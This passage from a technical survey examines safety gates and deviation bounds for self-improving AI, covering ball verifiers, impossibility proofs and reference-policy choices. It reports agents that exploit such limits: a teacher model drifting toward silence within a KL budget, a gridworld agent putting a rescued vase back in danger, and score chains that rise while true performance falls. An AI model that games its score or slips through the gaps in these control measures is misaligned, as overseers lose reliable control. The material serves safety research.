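where β is less than 1 and C depends on β and on how much the two groups differ. If δ shrinks in proportion to 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, and the groups overlap enough, β can be close enough to 1 that the right-hand side also has a finite sum. As an example, take two groups with normal distributions one standard deviation apart, and allow one unsafe acceptance on average over the whole run. The best possible classifier then accepts about 9 safe changes in 100 steps and about 87 in a million.

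Scrivens lists several exceptions to the theorem. It doesn't apply if the features perfectly separate safe changes from unsafe ones, or if the risk shrinks very slowly, for instance as 1/(n ln² n). It also may not apply when the system can make only a discrete set of changes. For short runs, a classifier may accept enough changes to be useful.

Gathering more evidence is another way to avoid this problem. Longer tests make safe and unsafe changes easier to tell apart, so C need not stay fixed. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against always relying on the same few measurements, but it does not rule out tests that become more demanding over time.

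### Measuring the distance from a verified version

Scrivens recommends replacing the classifier with a ball verifier. It starts from a version θ₀ that the designers have already checked on a fixed list of scenarios. For a robot controller, let m be the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle across those scenarios. Let L be a Lipschitz constant, which means that changing the parameters by a distance x moves the robot's path by at most Lx. The gate accepts a new version θ if

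‖θ − θ₀‖ < r, where r = m/L.

Accepted versions are provably safe. The path moves by at most L‖θ − θ₀‖, which is less than Lr = m, so the robot still can't reach an obstacle. The gate only measures a distance, so it needs no simulation. In a test on a controller with 240 parameters, r was 0.0208 and all 200 sampled versions inside the ball were safe.

The ball verifier avoids the theorem because the ball contains only safe versions, so safe and unsafe versions don't overlap there. Scrivens presents this as a fundamental difference between classification and verification, but the verifier also sorts changes into two groups, and a classifier that could read all the parameters could use the same rule. The important difference is that the verifier relies on a proven fact about a region of parameter space, while the theorem's classifiers use features that leave safe and unsafe versions mixed together.

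### The GPT-2 test

Scrivens also tried the verifier on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, after adding 147,456 adjustable ones. A change counted as safe if it kept perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, below 32.6, twice the fine-tuned model's 16.3. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, and 8 of 100 outside it were unsafe.

The gate accepted 50 of the 142 safe changes in the sample, a reported rate of 0.352. This rate depends on how many points Scrivens chose to draw inside and outside the ball, so it does not estimate how often the gate would accept safe changes proposed by a real system.

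The test is also limited evidence for the formula because it covered a much smaller radius than the formula allows. The margin m was 16.31 and the estimated L was 0.168, so the formula's radius, m/L, is about 97. Scrivens capped the radius at half the length of the parameter vector and tested a ball of radius 2.53. Perplexity inside this ball rose by at most about 0.05, which left it far below the threshold. All eight unsafe changes were farther away than 1.5 times the tested radius, or about 3.8. If any of them was closer than 97, the estimated L was too low and the gate would have accepted an unsafe version without the cap.

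That estimate may well be too low. Scrivens measured how perplexity changed along 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five, but with 147,456 parameters, random directions almost always miss the steepest one. If perplexity changed linearly, the slope in a typical random direction would be about 1/384 of the steepest slope, because 384 is the square root of 147,456. Even the steepest of 100 random directions would usually have less than one per cent of the maximum slope, and a factor of five is far too small to make up the difference. Training also moves the parameters in directions chosen to change the model's predictions, not in random ones.

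Scrivens has proven bounds on L for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, so the guarantee for them doesn't depend on an estimate. For language models, the proven bounds allow only a few training steps inside the ball, about 3.5 for a network with GPT-2's dimensions and about 2.3 for one with the dimensions of Qwen-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model.

Perplexity is also a poor definition of safety. A model could learn to help with a crime while predicting ordinary text as well as before. A small parameter distance would then certify only that the model still predicts text well.

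### Many acceptances inside one ball

Scrivens claims that the ball verifier allows unbounded utility. The claim depends on defining utility as the sum, over all steps, of the probability of accepting a safe change. The ball stays fixed, so if the distribution of proposals does too, the probability stays constant and the sum grows without limit. But a safe change need not improve the system, so a system that switched forever between two settings inside the ball would have unbounded utility by this definition.

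Every accepted version lies within r of the same point. If performance changes by at most K per unit of distance, the total improvement cannot exceed Kr, however many changes the gate accepts. This limit is a drawback for a system that needs to keep improving, but it is what designers want from a tighten-only constraint. The ball is a fixed bound on how far the parameters can deviate, and L converts it into a bound on behaviour. Designers can shrink r at any time without weakening the guarantee.

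To move further, the system has to verify a new version inside the ball and draw another ball around it. Scrivens (2026) tested this method, called ball chaining, in a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*. On a simulated robot arm, ten links raised the reward by 4.31 on average over five runs, and the system accepted no unsafe versions. The paper also reports that in tests on a controller with 240 parameters, 18 kinds of classifier all failed the two conditions for safe self-improvement.

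The companion paper also describes fine-tuning a Qwen model with 7.6 billion parameters for 200 steps. The centre changed 42 times, the model covered a distance of 234 times the radius of a single ball, and the checks detected no violations. If the balls are all the same size, 42 changes can move the centre by at most 42 radii, so the larger figure must count distance along a winding path or include larger balls later in the chain.

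These results show that a system can improve by moving from ball to ball. But the language-model experiment again used an estimated L with a safety factor of five, and Scrivens states that the experiment does not validate the definition of safety. Chaining requires a new check, which may take a lot of computation, at every new centre. Because each move replaces the reference, chaining no longer limits the total distance from the original version.

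### No gate is both sound and complete

All these gates reject some good changes, and in general this is unavoidable. A gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that if the programs a gate checks may run for any length of time, no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete.

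To prove this, give a program a score of 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when its input is 0. Otherwise its score is 0. Let the current program p output 0, so that its score is 0, and suppose that V is a sound and complete gate. Now write a candidate program q that works as follows:

1. It runs V on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If V accepts the proposal, q outputs 0.
3. If V rejects the proposal, q outputs 1.

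The program q has to refer to its own code, which is possible by Kleene's recursion theorem. Since V always reaches a decision, q always stops. If V accepts q, then q scores 0 and is not an improvement, so V isn't sound. If V rejects q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement, so V isn't complete. Both cases contradict the assumption, so no such gate exists.

The same proof works for any score that depends only on what programs do, as long as some program scores higher than another. One such score gives 1 to programs within ε of a reference policy and 0 to all others. So if programs may run without limit, no automatic gate can accept exactly those that satisfy a deviation bound.

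A conservative gate avoids the theorem's limit by giving up completeness. If V rejects q, it misses a real improvement but accepts nothing bad. A gate that rejects everything is trivially sound. A more useful gate accepts a change only with a proof of improvement that the gate can check. Moser and colleagues classify the Gödel machine this way and show that such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements. These misses don't violate a tighten-only constraint, because it never requires the system to accept a change.

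Moser and colleagues also rule out several ways around the theorem:

- **Randomness.** A gate that flips coins and errs at most a third of the time can't exist either, because a deterministic program could work through all the coin sequences and take the majority decision.
- **Secrecy.** Hiding the gate's code makes a bad candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists.
- **Searching.** A program that only has to find one improvement among a list of proposals, when the list contains one, faces the same contradiction.

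The theorem doesn't cover human judgment, because a person who reviews changes is not a computer program in the required sense. It also concerns the worst case, and many ordinary changes are easy to judge.

### A rising score and falling performance

The contradiction disappears if the gate scores programs only on what they do within a time limit and evaluates a limited number of proposals. The gate can then run every candidate up to the limit and compare the scores. A candidate that tried to run the whole gate inside itself would exceed the limit and score 0. This makes the gate sound and complete, but only for the time-limited score.

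Moser and colleagues show how repeated improvements in this score can make a system worse. Take six tasks and a program that solves all of them, but too slowly to meet the time limit. Each modification makes the program fast on one more task and makes it fail on another:

| Version | Solved quickly | Solved slowly | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
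| After 1 change | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After 2 changes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After 3 changes | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts every change because the measured score rises each time, but the true score falls from 6 to 3. In general, with 2k tasks, the measured score rises from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k. An error budget would not help, since the gate measures each score without error. The chain also involves no deception or self-reference.

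Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally testing with a longer time limit, which would reveal the lost solutions. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the system adapted to the testing schedule. A limit on deviation from the original program would also help. Each change makes the program's final answer differ from the original's on one more task, so a rule allowing different answers on at most one task in six would stop the chain after the first change. The rule would also require letting the original program finish or keeping a record of its answers.

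### Limiting what the system can learn to fit

A gate can also fail because the system becomes too flexible for the available data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies systems that change the family of predictors they can learn. It measures a family's flexibility by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way.

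Suppose a system sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d can fit any labels on d + 1 points, so one of degree 9 can fit ten points even if their labels are random. If the system raises the degree whenever this improves its fit to the data it already has, it can eventually fit any finite set of examples without learning anything that holds for new ones.

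Wang and colleagues prove that a system keeps a general guarantee of learning from enough data if and only if the family of all predictors it could ever reach has finite VC dimension. Limiting each version's family separately isn't enough, because many small families can together form a very flexible one. The guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of data, and they acknowledge that large neural networks often learn far better than such worst-case theory predicts.

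Their acceptance rule has two gates. The capacity gate requires the new family to lie inside a fixed larger family whose VC dimension is at most K. The validation gate requires the error rate measured on separate data to fall by at least 2e + τ, where e is the largest likely measurement error and τ is the smallest improvement worth accepting. The old and new measured rates may each be wrong by up to e, so a measured fall of 2e + τ means a true fall of at least τ.

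The capacity gate removes the need for an error budget. With high probability, the measurement error is at most e for every predictor in the fixed family at once, so the system can test any number of changes on the same data without increasing the overall probability of a mistake. Wu and colleagues have to divide their error budget among the tests because they don't limit what the candidates may be.

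The drawback is a stricter test. Ignoring constant factors, e is about √(K/n), where n is the number of validation examples. With K = 100 and 10,000 examples, e is about 0.1, so a change would have to cut the measured error rate by more than 20 percentage points. With a million examples, a cut of a little over two points would be enough.

The gate can also accept only a finite number of changes. If the system starts with an error rate of 0.30, the best predictor in the fixed family has an error rate of 0.10, and τ is 0.02, the gate can accept at most ten changes. In Scrivens's work, by contrast, the number of accepted changes is unlimited, but they need not improve anything.

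Wang and colleagues let the capacity limit K grow with the number of training examples, so their rule can become more permissive over time. A tighten-only version would keep K at its initial value or lower it. The guarantee also requires the gate to stay fixed, because a system that benefits from extra flexibility has a reason to weaken the limit. Designers can make the gate unchangeable, enforce it from outside the system, or require every change to it to preserve the capacity limit. Wang and colleagues note that the last option requires a second gate to protect the first, and so on, and they don't claim to have solved this regress.

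## Which reference: fixed, moving or learned

Every limit on deviation depends on the reference policy ρ. Designers can keep the original ρ permanently, replace it as the system improves, or train a model to imitate people they trust and use that model as ρ.

A fixed reference goes out of date. Suppose a new law entitles every customer with a recalled product to a refund. The refund program's reference pays these customers with probability 0.09, so under a total variation bound of 0.10 the program can pay at most 19 per cent of them. It breaks the law in at least 81 per cent of cases, whatever evidence it has about the new rule. The bound also limits how far the program can correct the reference's mistakes. If the reference ρ makes a mistake with probability m in some situation, every policy within ε of ρ makes it with probability at least m − ε.

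### How small steps add up

Re-centring, which means replacing the reference with a later policy, solves this problem but lets small changes accumulate. Suppose the designers re-centre on the current policy each time it reaches the limit of 0.10. The probability of a refund can then rise from 0.09 to 0.59 in five steps of 0.10. After the fifth re-centring, the reference is (0.40, 0.59, 0.01), which is a total variation distance of 0.50 from the original, and the program may move another 0.10 from there.

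The bound stayed at 0.10 throughout, so it never loosened. But the proof that the permitted sets are nested also requires ρ to stay fixed, so it fails here.

Lowering the bound at each re-centring limits total movement only if the bound falls fast enough. If the designers halve it each time, the total movement stays below 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.20. If they use 0.10, then 0.10/2, then 0.10/3 and so on, the sum has no limit and the program can eventually reach any policy.

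### Re-centring inside the old bound

Designers can re-centre without permitting anything new if they reduce the bound by the distance that the reference moves. Let ρ′ be the new reference, δ the largest distance between ρ′ and ρ in any situation in the domain, and ε′ the new bound. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so any policy π within ε′ of ρ′ satisfies

d(π, ρ) ≤ d(π, ρ′) + d(ρ′, ρ) ≤ ε′ + δ.

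If ε′ ≤ ε − δ, the right-hand side is at most ε, so the old bound already permitted π. Moving the reference by 0.04 therefore reduces a bound of 0.10 to 0.06.

Suppose the shop is happy with a modest rise in refunds and re-centres on (0.86, 0.13, 0.01). The highest refund probability the program can reach is 0.19 both before and after. But the old bound let it stop paying refunds altogether, or raise the probability of account closure to 0.11. The new bound keeps the refund probability at 0.07 or more and the closure probability at 0.07 or less. Re-centring this way narrows the permitted set around behaviour that has worked well. It doesn't help the customers with recalled products, who need a policy far outside the original set.

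The rule also tightens the bound every time the reference moves, even if the move reverses an earlier one. If the reference moves by 0.04 and then returns to its starting point, the remaining bound is only 0.02. To avoid this, designers can keep the old limit and add a second one around the new reference. A policy then has to satisfy both, so the permitted set can't grow, whatever the size of the second limit. This works for any measure of deviation, but designers have to store every old reference and check policies against each one.

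### Why the subtraction fails for KL divergence

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so subtracting δ from the limit is not enough to preserve the original bound. Suppose the limit is 0.10 nats and the shop re-centres from (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) to (0.81, 0.18, 0.01), which is 0.039 nats away. Subtraction leaves a limit of 0.061. The policy (0.67, 0.32, 0.01) passes because it is 0.057 nats from the new reference, but it is 0.21 nats from the original, more than twice the original limit.

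An exact identity shows where the extra divergence comes from:

KL(π ‖ ρ) = KL(π ‖ ρ′) + the average under π of ln(ρ′/ρ).

The distance the reference moved, KL(ρ′ ‖ ρ), is the average of the same log-ratio under ρ′. The new policy can put more probability on the actions that re-centring made more likely, which raises its average above that distance. If those actions were extremely rare under ρ, the excess has no upper limit, so no formula that uses only ε and δ can repair the rule, except by forbidding any further change.

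The rule does have a valid version for a likelihood-ratio cap, because ratios multiply. If the new reference makes no action more than twice as likely as the old one did, a cap of 10 has to fall to 5.

### Resets in language-model training

Developers of language models often re-centre without any such reduction. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes reinforcement learning with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001. Every 400 steps, the developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy. The first model, R1-Zero, was trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 such periods. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

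ProRL, a 2025 method for longer training runs, also resets the reference, replacing it with a recent copy of the policy and restarting the optimizer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers later work, explains that training otherwise stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence from a fixed reference comes to dominate the objective. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes the same remedy for a run whose scores on programming problems suddenly dropped, and for others that stopped improving while the KL divergence jumped.

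Resets greatly weaken the penalty for leaving the original model, even though the coefficient β stays the same. Each round that converges multiplies the probability of an action with score U by e^(U/β), before rescaling, so n rounds multiply it by e^(nU/β). The result is the best policy under a fixed reference with a coefficient of β/n. In the earlier example, where a one-in-a-million action has a lead of 1 point, a second round would raise that action's probability from about 0.02 to 0.998.

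*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested whether this weakening explains the benefit of resets. It compared resets against a fixed reference whose coefficient fell to β/i in round i, so that both methods had the same best policy in theory. The falling coefficient did notably better than a constant one, but resets did better still. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the policy near the region of good scores found in the previous round.

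*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest theoretical case for resets. It defines a model's coverage as the average number of attempts the model needs to produce one of the best possible answers, and constructs a problem in which the original model needs at most six. Standard policy-gradient training then drives the best answer's probability almost to zero. The expected reward still rises at every step, because probability moves from bad answers to fairly good ones. Training then receives almost no signal to favour the best answer and can need exponentially many steps to recover.

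A KL penalty with a fixed reference does not prevent this collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the highest reward, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after the probability of the best answer has fallen nearly to zero. If the reference is reset every round, the penalty can stay strong, because the policy has to improve only a little before the reference moves. Huang and colleagues prove that several algorithms of this kind reach near-optimal reward efficiently for a simplified class of policies built on fixed features.

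This is a good argument for resets when the score is right. But the theorem is about reaching the highest possible score, and a bound on deviation is meant for cases where designers don't trust the score that far.

Some developers drop the original reference entirely. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes the KL term, arguing that a model learning long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway, so "this restriction is not necessary". *UloRL* (2025) also removes it. DAPO scored 50 on AIME 2024, compared with 30 for the standard method, but its breakdown of the gain lists five other changes and has no separate entry for removing the KL term. Its developers also rewarded correct final answers instead of using a learned reward model, which removes one common reason for keeping a model near its starting point.

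DAPO compares each update with the previous policy. Its clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability above 1.28 times its value under that policy. Even if clipping strictly enforced that limit, a token that started with a probability of 0.01 could pass 0.90 in 19 rounds.

### Measuring drift from the initial model

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, made the opposite choice for a system that repeatedly revises its own answers. They measure drift from the initial model at every cycle, because comparisons between neighbouring cycles can hide a long-term trend. Their Goal Drift Index is a weighted sum of four differences between the original and current responses:

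- meaning, with a weight of 0.38;
- the spread of responses over several cycles, with a weight of 0.29;
- format and length, with a weight of 0.21;
- vocabulary, with a weight of 0.12.

A small set of tasks with human labels determined the weights and a threshold of 0.44, above which the process stops.

The researchers ran Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters, for up to 20 cycles on each of 189 tasks:

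| Task | Quality at start | Quality at end | Mean drift index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 |

Drift rose in the early cycles and levelled off by the third to fifth. The programming and mathematics tasks produced no violations of the stated constraints, but the truthfulness tasks produced 170, of which 91 were fabrications.

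These results show that a system can improve its answers while staying within a fixed distance of its starting point, but not that the limit made it safer. Sahoo and colleagues ran no comparison without the safeguards and only suggest that drift would probably have been higher. The stopping rule also partly explains the low averages. The paper gives two incompatible figures for how many tasks converged, 27.5 and 91.5 per cent; its count of 173 out of 189 matches the second. Each cycle changed the prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence about systems that change their own parameters.

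The index also counts corrections as drift. If the first answer to a mathematics problem is wrong, the right answer may differ from it in meaning, length and vocabulary. The problem is more serious when the starting model is misaligned, and Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that measures distance from such a model may not reveal the misalignment.

### When the reference is an imitation

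Designers rarely know the probability of each action that the people they trust might take, so in practice the reference is a model that learned to predict those people. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the model is an ideal Bayesian predictor, a limit on KL divergence from it can fail badly in unfamiliar situations.

Part of the problem is the direction of the divergence. Training keeps KL(people ‖ model) small, which penalizes the model heavily for giving too little probability to things people do, but only lightly for giving some to things they never do. Suppose the shop's staff never close an account, and the model gives closing one a probability of 0.001. This adds only about 0.001 nats to KL(staff ‖ model). If a program copied the model exactly, KL(program ‖ model) would be zero, but KL(program ‖ staff) would be infinite.

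A Bayesian predictor has good reason to leave such probabilities above zero. It starts with many hypotheses about the staff, initially gives shorter ones more weight, and discards those that the records contradict. Suppose every recorded request was in dollars. For each hypothesis about how staff behave, there is another that makes the same predictions until the first request in yen, and from then on predicts whatever actions maximize the program's score. The existing records can't favour the first hypothesis over the second, because the two have made identical predictions so far.

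The second hypothesis has only a slightly longer description than the first. The extra Δ bits encode the score, the triggering event, one number related to the target score, and the constant-length code that searches for a good plan. The predictor therefore gives the second hypothesis at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. When a request in yen arrives, switching to near-optimal pursuit of the score adds at most Δ bits of KL divergence, or about 0.69Δ nats. If Δ were 20, that would be at most 14 nats.

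This is the total divergence from here on, no matter how long the system runs. After the switch, every further score-maximizing action fits the second kind of hypothesis, so the predictor assigns high probability to more such actions and the divergence hardly grows. The bound applies even if the staff would never behave this way.

More training data barely helps. Records in yen would rule out that trigger, but the system could wait for some other simple event that has never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the safe KL limit can rise only extremely slowly as data accumulate.

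The theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and that no computer can run. It matters for safety only if near-maximal scores are dangerous, as Cohen and colleagues argue they often are for capable systems. The argument is weaker against a likelihood-ratio cap over whole plans than against a KL limit, because the cap keeps a dangerous plan unlikely if the model assigns it a very low probability.

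### The silent teacher

The experiment in which a teacher learned to say nothing tested this argument on a real model. The reference was Mixtral, an open language model trained to predict text. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent could also switch from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into the episode. With a limit of 10 nats, it couldn't switch the spacing, but it used nearly all 10 to move towards silence and partly succeeded.

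A limit of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations behind the training text includes a teacher who stays silent while a student apologizes for being a bother. They conclude that the agent was probably more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the text, although it was within 10 nats of the model that imitated them.

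The fine-tuned teachers were also worse. Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared pairs of transcripts and chose the original model over the 10-nat agent 84.7 per cent of the time and over the 20-nat agent 88.7 per cent.

The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can, with only a small KL divergence from an imitator, redirect it into simple behaviour that the humans it imitates would hardly ever show. It does not test the claim that score-maximizing behaviour is generally simple, since silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little.

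### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them allows. Suppose three hypotheses about the shop's staff remain plausible when the first request in yen arrives:

| | Refer | Refund | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
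| First hypothesis | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Second hypothesis | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Third hypothesis | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0 |

The imitator's probabilities add up to 0.85, and the remaining 0.15 is the probability that it asks a person for help. One plausible hypothesis is enough to rule out an action, so no system with a finite KL divergence from this imitator can close the account.

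If the true description of the staff is in the plausible set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the staff do. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the staff, so a limit of b nats from the imitator also keeps the system within b nats of the staff. Designers can raise the probability that the true description stays in the set as high as they wish by keeping less probable hypotheses, but this makes requests for help more frequent.

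The imitator is a cautious estimate of the staff, who are the fixed reference, and it changes as it learns. When records eliminate a hypothesis, the lowest remaining probability can rise, and the system may do things it previously could not. These changes don't accumulate into unlimited drift, because every permitted policy stays within b nats of the staff.

An earlier result by Cohen and others shows that the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help is finite over all time, so requests become rare. But nobody yet knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator for a large model, so no experiment has tested it. A group of separately trained models might approximate the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the group might miss the hypothesis that matters. They also accept that staying close to human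 behaviour limits how far a system can surpass it.

### Comparing the world with a baseline

Researchers on side effects face the same choice in another form. They penalize an agent for how far the world has moved from a baseline state, for example by measuring how many other states the agent can no longer reach. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines in small grid worlds. Each baseline misjudges some actions:

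| Baseline | State used for comparison | Example of a misjudged action |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Taking a customer's sushi away counts as preserving the world |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Putting a rescued vase back in danger counts as undoing an impact |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its last action | Driving through a red light counts as having no impact |

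In the sushi example, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person. Once the person has eaten it, the agent can't restore the starting state, so a starting-state penalty gives the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt. Agents took it off under both penalties that measure the size of an impact.

An inaction baseline avoids this, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. It fails when the agent's task is to take a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

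Stepwise inaction passed both tests, but *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) describes a case it gets wrong. An agent drives a car towards a crossing with a red light and a pedestrian. It receives the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. After that, the car will hit the pedestrian if the agent does nothing, so the baseline includes the collision and the agent gets no credit for braking. A moving reference policy has the same weakness, because it treats the effects of earlier changes as normal.

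Vika prefers to return to the ordinary inaction baseline and prevent the vase problem by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is safe. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that continuing rewards give the agent a reason to avoid being shut down, and that many tasks have no clear moment of completion. They conclude that none of the existing baselines is satisfactory.

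Lindner and colleagues also point out that doing nothing is sometimes dangerous. A car on a highway will probably crash if its controller stops acting. Krakovna and colleagues note that on a winding road, an agent judged against inaction is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because inaction would have caused a crash that spilled it too. Following the road would be a better baseline, but such a policy is hard to define for every task.

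A fixed reference policy avoids some of these errors because it specifies how to respond to the present situation rather than a state to preserve. For example, a careful driving policy brakes at a red light even if an earlier mistake brought the car there too fast. But someone has to supply a policy that is competent in every situation where the limit applies.

### What would settle the choice

Records of how quickly the standard for good behaviour changes would help designers decide whether a fixed reference is practical. If the shop's managers would have wanted to change the program's response probabilities by at most 0.03 over the past five years, a fixed reference with a bound of 0.10 gives the program ample room. But if a single legal change requires a shift of 0.91, as in the recall example, the shop needs either a new reference or a separate rule for the affected cases.

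The case for a moving reference depends on how reliably reviewers find faults in each replacement. Errors accumulate over repeated resets, as they do in an acceptance gate. If each review has an independent one per cent risk of letting a harmful change through, the chance of this happening at least once in 26 resets is about 23 per cent. Designers could estimate the error rate by planting known faults in candidate references. An experiment could also run the same self-improving system with limits measured from the original, from the latest version and from neither, and test all three for harms that the score leaves out. The main evidence in the work on language models is higher scores after a reset, which cannot show whether such harms occurred.

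The important test of a learned reference is how much probability it gives, in unfamiliar situations, to actions the trusted people would never take. Designers could hold back whole categories of request from training, ask the trusted people how they would handle them, and use an optimizer to search for actions that the model allows but those people reject. Random samples alone would miss most of these actions, because the model rarely produces them without such a search.

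## Where the bound has to hold

The constraint limits deviation in every situation in the domain D, but D usually has too many situations to check one by one. Developers therefore tend to limit the average deviation over the situations that come up. A system can satisfy an average limit and still behave in an entirely new way in rare situations.

### One situation in 10,000

Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from a customer who claims a parcel arrived empty. The reference policy ρ always refers these claims to staff. After a self-modification, the refund program always pays them and treats every other request as before. The program's average total variation distance from ρ is 0.0001, because the distance is 1 in one situation out of 10,000 and zero in the rest. Its worst-case distance is 1, the highest value possible.

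An average limit of 0.01 would let the program depart completely from ρ in one per cent of situations. An average KL limit has the same weakness. If ρ paid one in 1,000 of the empty-parcel claims, a program that always paid them would have a KL divergence from ρ of 6.9 nats on each of those claims, but only 0.0007 nats on average.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the largest divergence between two policies cannot be calculated from the average divergence. Their proof uses two policies that differ by 1 nat in a single context, which occurs with probability p. As p shrinks, the average falls towards zero while the maximum stays at 1 nat.

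The average is still a reasonable measure of lost return. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) proves that an average KL limit restricts the return a single update can lose. For long text, *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* derives one guarantee from the average and one from the maximum, and finds the average version tighter. Schulman and colleagues chose the average because a limit in every state creates too many constraints to solve, and the two versions performed similarly in their experiments.

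These results suit harms whose total is proportional to how often they occur. If the shop handles a million requests a year and each wrongly paid claim costs it 50, the change costs at most 5,000 a year. A bound on the average protects much less when a single occurrence would be a disaster, or when somebody can choose which situations arise. A fraudster who discovers how the program treats empty-parcel claims can send only those claims.

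Limits on the average leave large local deviations in practice. *Policy Search by Target Distribution Learning for Continuous Control* (2019) set the average KL limit of trust-region policy optimization at 0.01 and found that the largest divergence in samples of 2,048 transitions was up to two orders of magnitude above the limit. The true maximum may have been higher, because 2,048 independent draws have about an 81 per cent chance of missing a one-in-10,000 situation.

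### Whose visits count

An average also depends on how often each situation arises, and a new policy can change that. Customers may notice that the program pays empty-parcel claims without question. If these claims rise to one request in 100, the average distance from ρ rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, although the program has not changed again and its worst-case distance is still 1. An average over the old records would still be 0.0001.

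Robots that learn by copying demonstrations face a similar problem. A slightly misaligned grasp can put the robot in a position no demonstration covers, where it makes further errors. *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success when the robot acts on its own. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe DAgger, a training method that addresses this by asking an expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches.

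Schulman and colleagues average over the states the old policy visited, because they have records of those. Li and colleagues calculate how misleading this can be for a language model that writes 4,096 tokens. Even if the KL divergence is at most 0.0001 at every token, their upper bound on the shift in the distribution of contexts at the last token is 0.45 in total variation. If the largest possible reward is 1, the classical bound on the error from ignoring such shifts is 1,677. Their best bounds, which require further assumptions, are between 4.1 and 8.2, still too large to guarantee anything in this example.

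Early changes matter most because they affect everything written afterwards. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore weights its limit by a token's position and adds a budget for the divergence accumulated so far.

Designers can enforce the limit as each situation arises, so they don't have to predict visits. Software outside the program calculates both policies' probabilities for the current request and blends them if they are too far apart. With a limit of 0.10, it would blend 10 per cent of the new policy with 90 per cent of ρ for an empty-parcel claim, so the program would pay the claim with probability 0.10. This limits the worst-case distance to 0.10 without a list of situations, though the shop has to run both policies on every request. Cohen and colleagues define their KL limit similarly, by taking the largest divergence over all sequences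 of observations the agent might receive.

### Where the reference has never acted

Checking every request requires an answer from ρ each time, and ρ may not have a trustworthy one. If ρ is an old program, it will produce probabilities even for a request in a language it can't process, but nobody has reason to trust them. If ρ is a group of staff, they may have no procedure for a new kind of complaint. A model trained to imitate them will guess what they would do, and an optimizer can exploit the guess.

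If D excludes such situations, the system can do anything in them, but if D includes them, the system may have no permitted action. Cohen and colleagues let their pessimistic imitator decline to act, because it rules out every action if its hypotheses disagree enough.

Designers have three main alternatives to an unreliable reference: a fallback action, a request for help, and a ban on entering the situation.

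A fallback suits systems that have to act at once. Luo and colleagues describe the Neural Simplex Architecture, which hands control to a simpler controller when a learned one issues a potentially unsafe command. Its developers tested it on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. The learned controller continues to train and later regains control. The method fails if the simpler controller can't handle the situation either. For example, a car whose fallback is to stop would not be safe in the fast lane of a highway.

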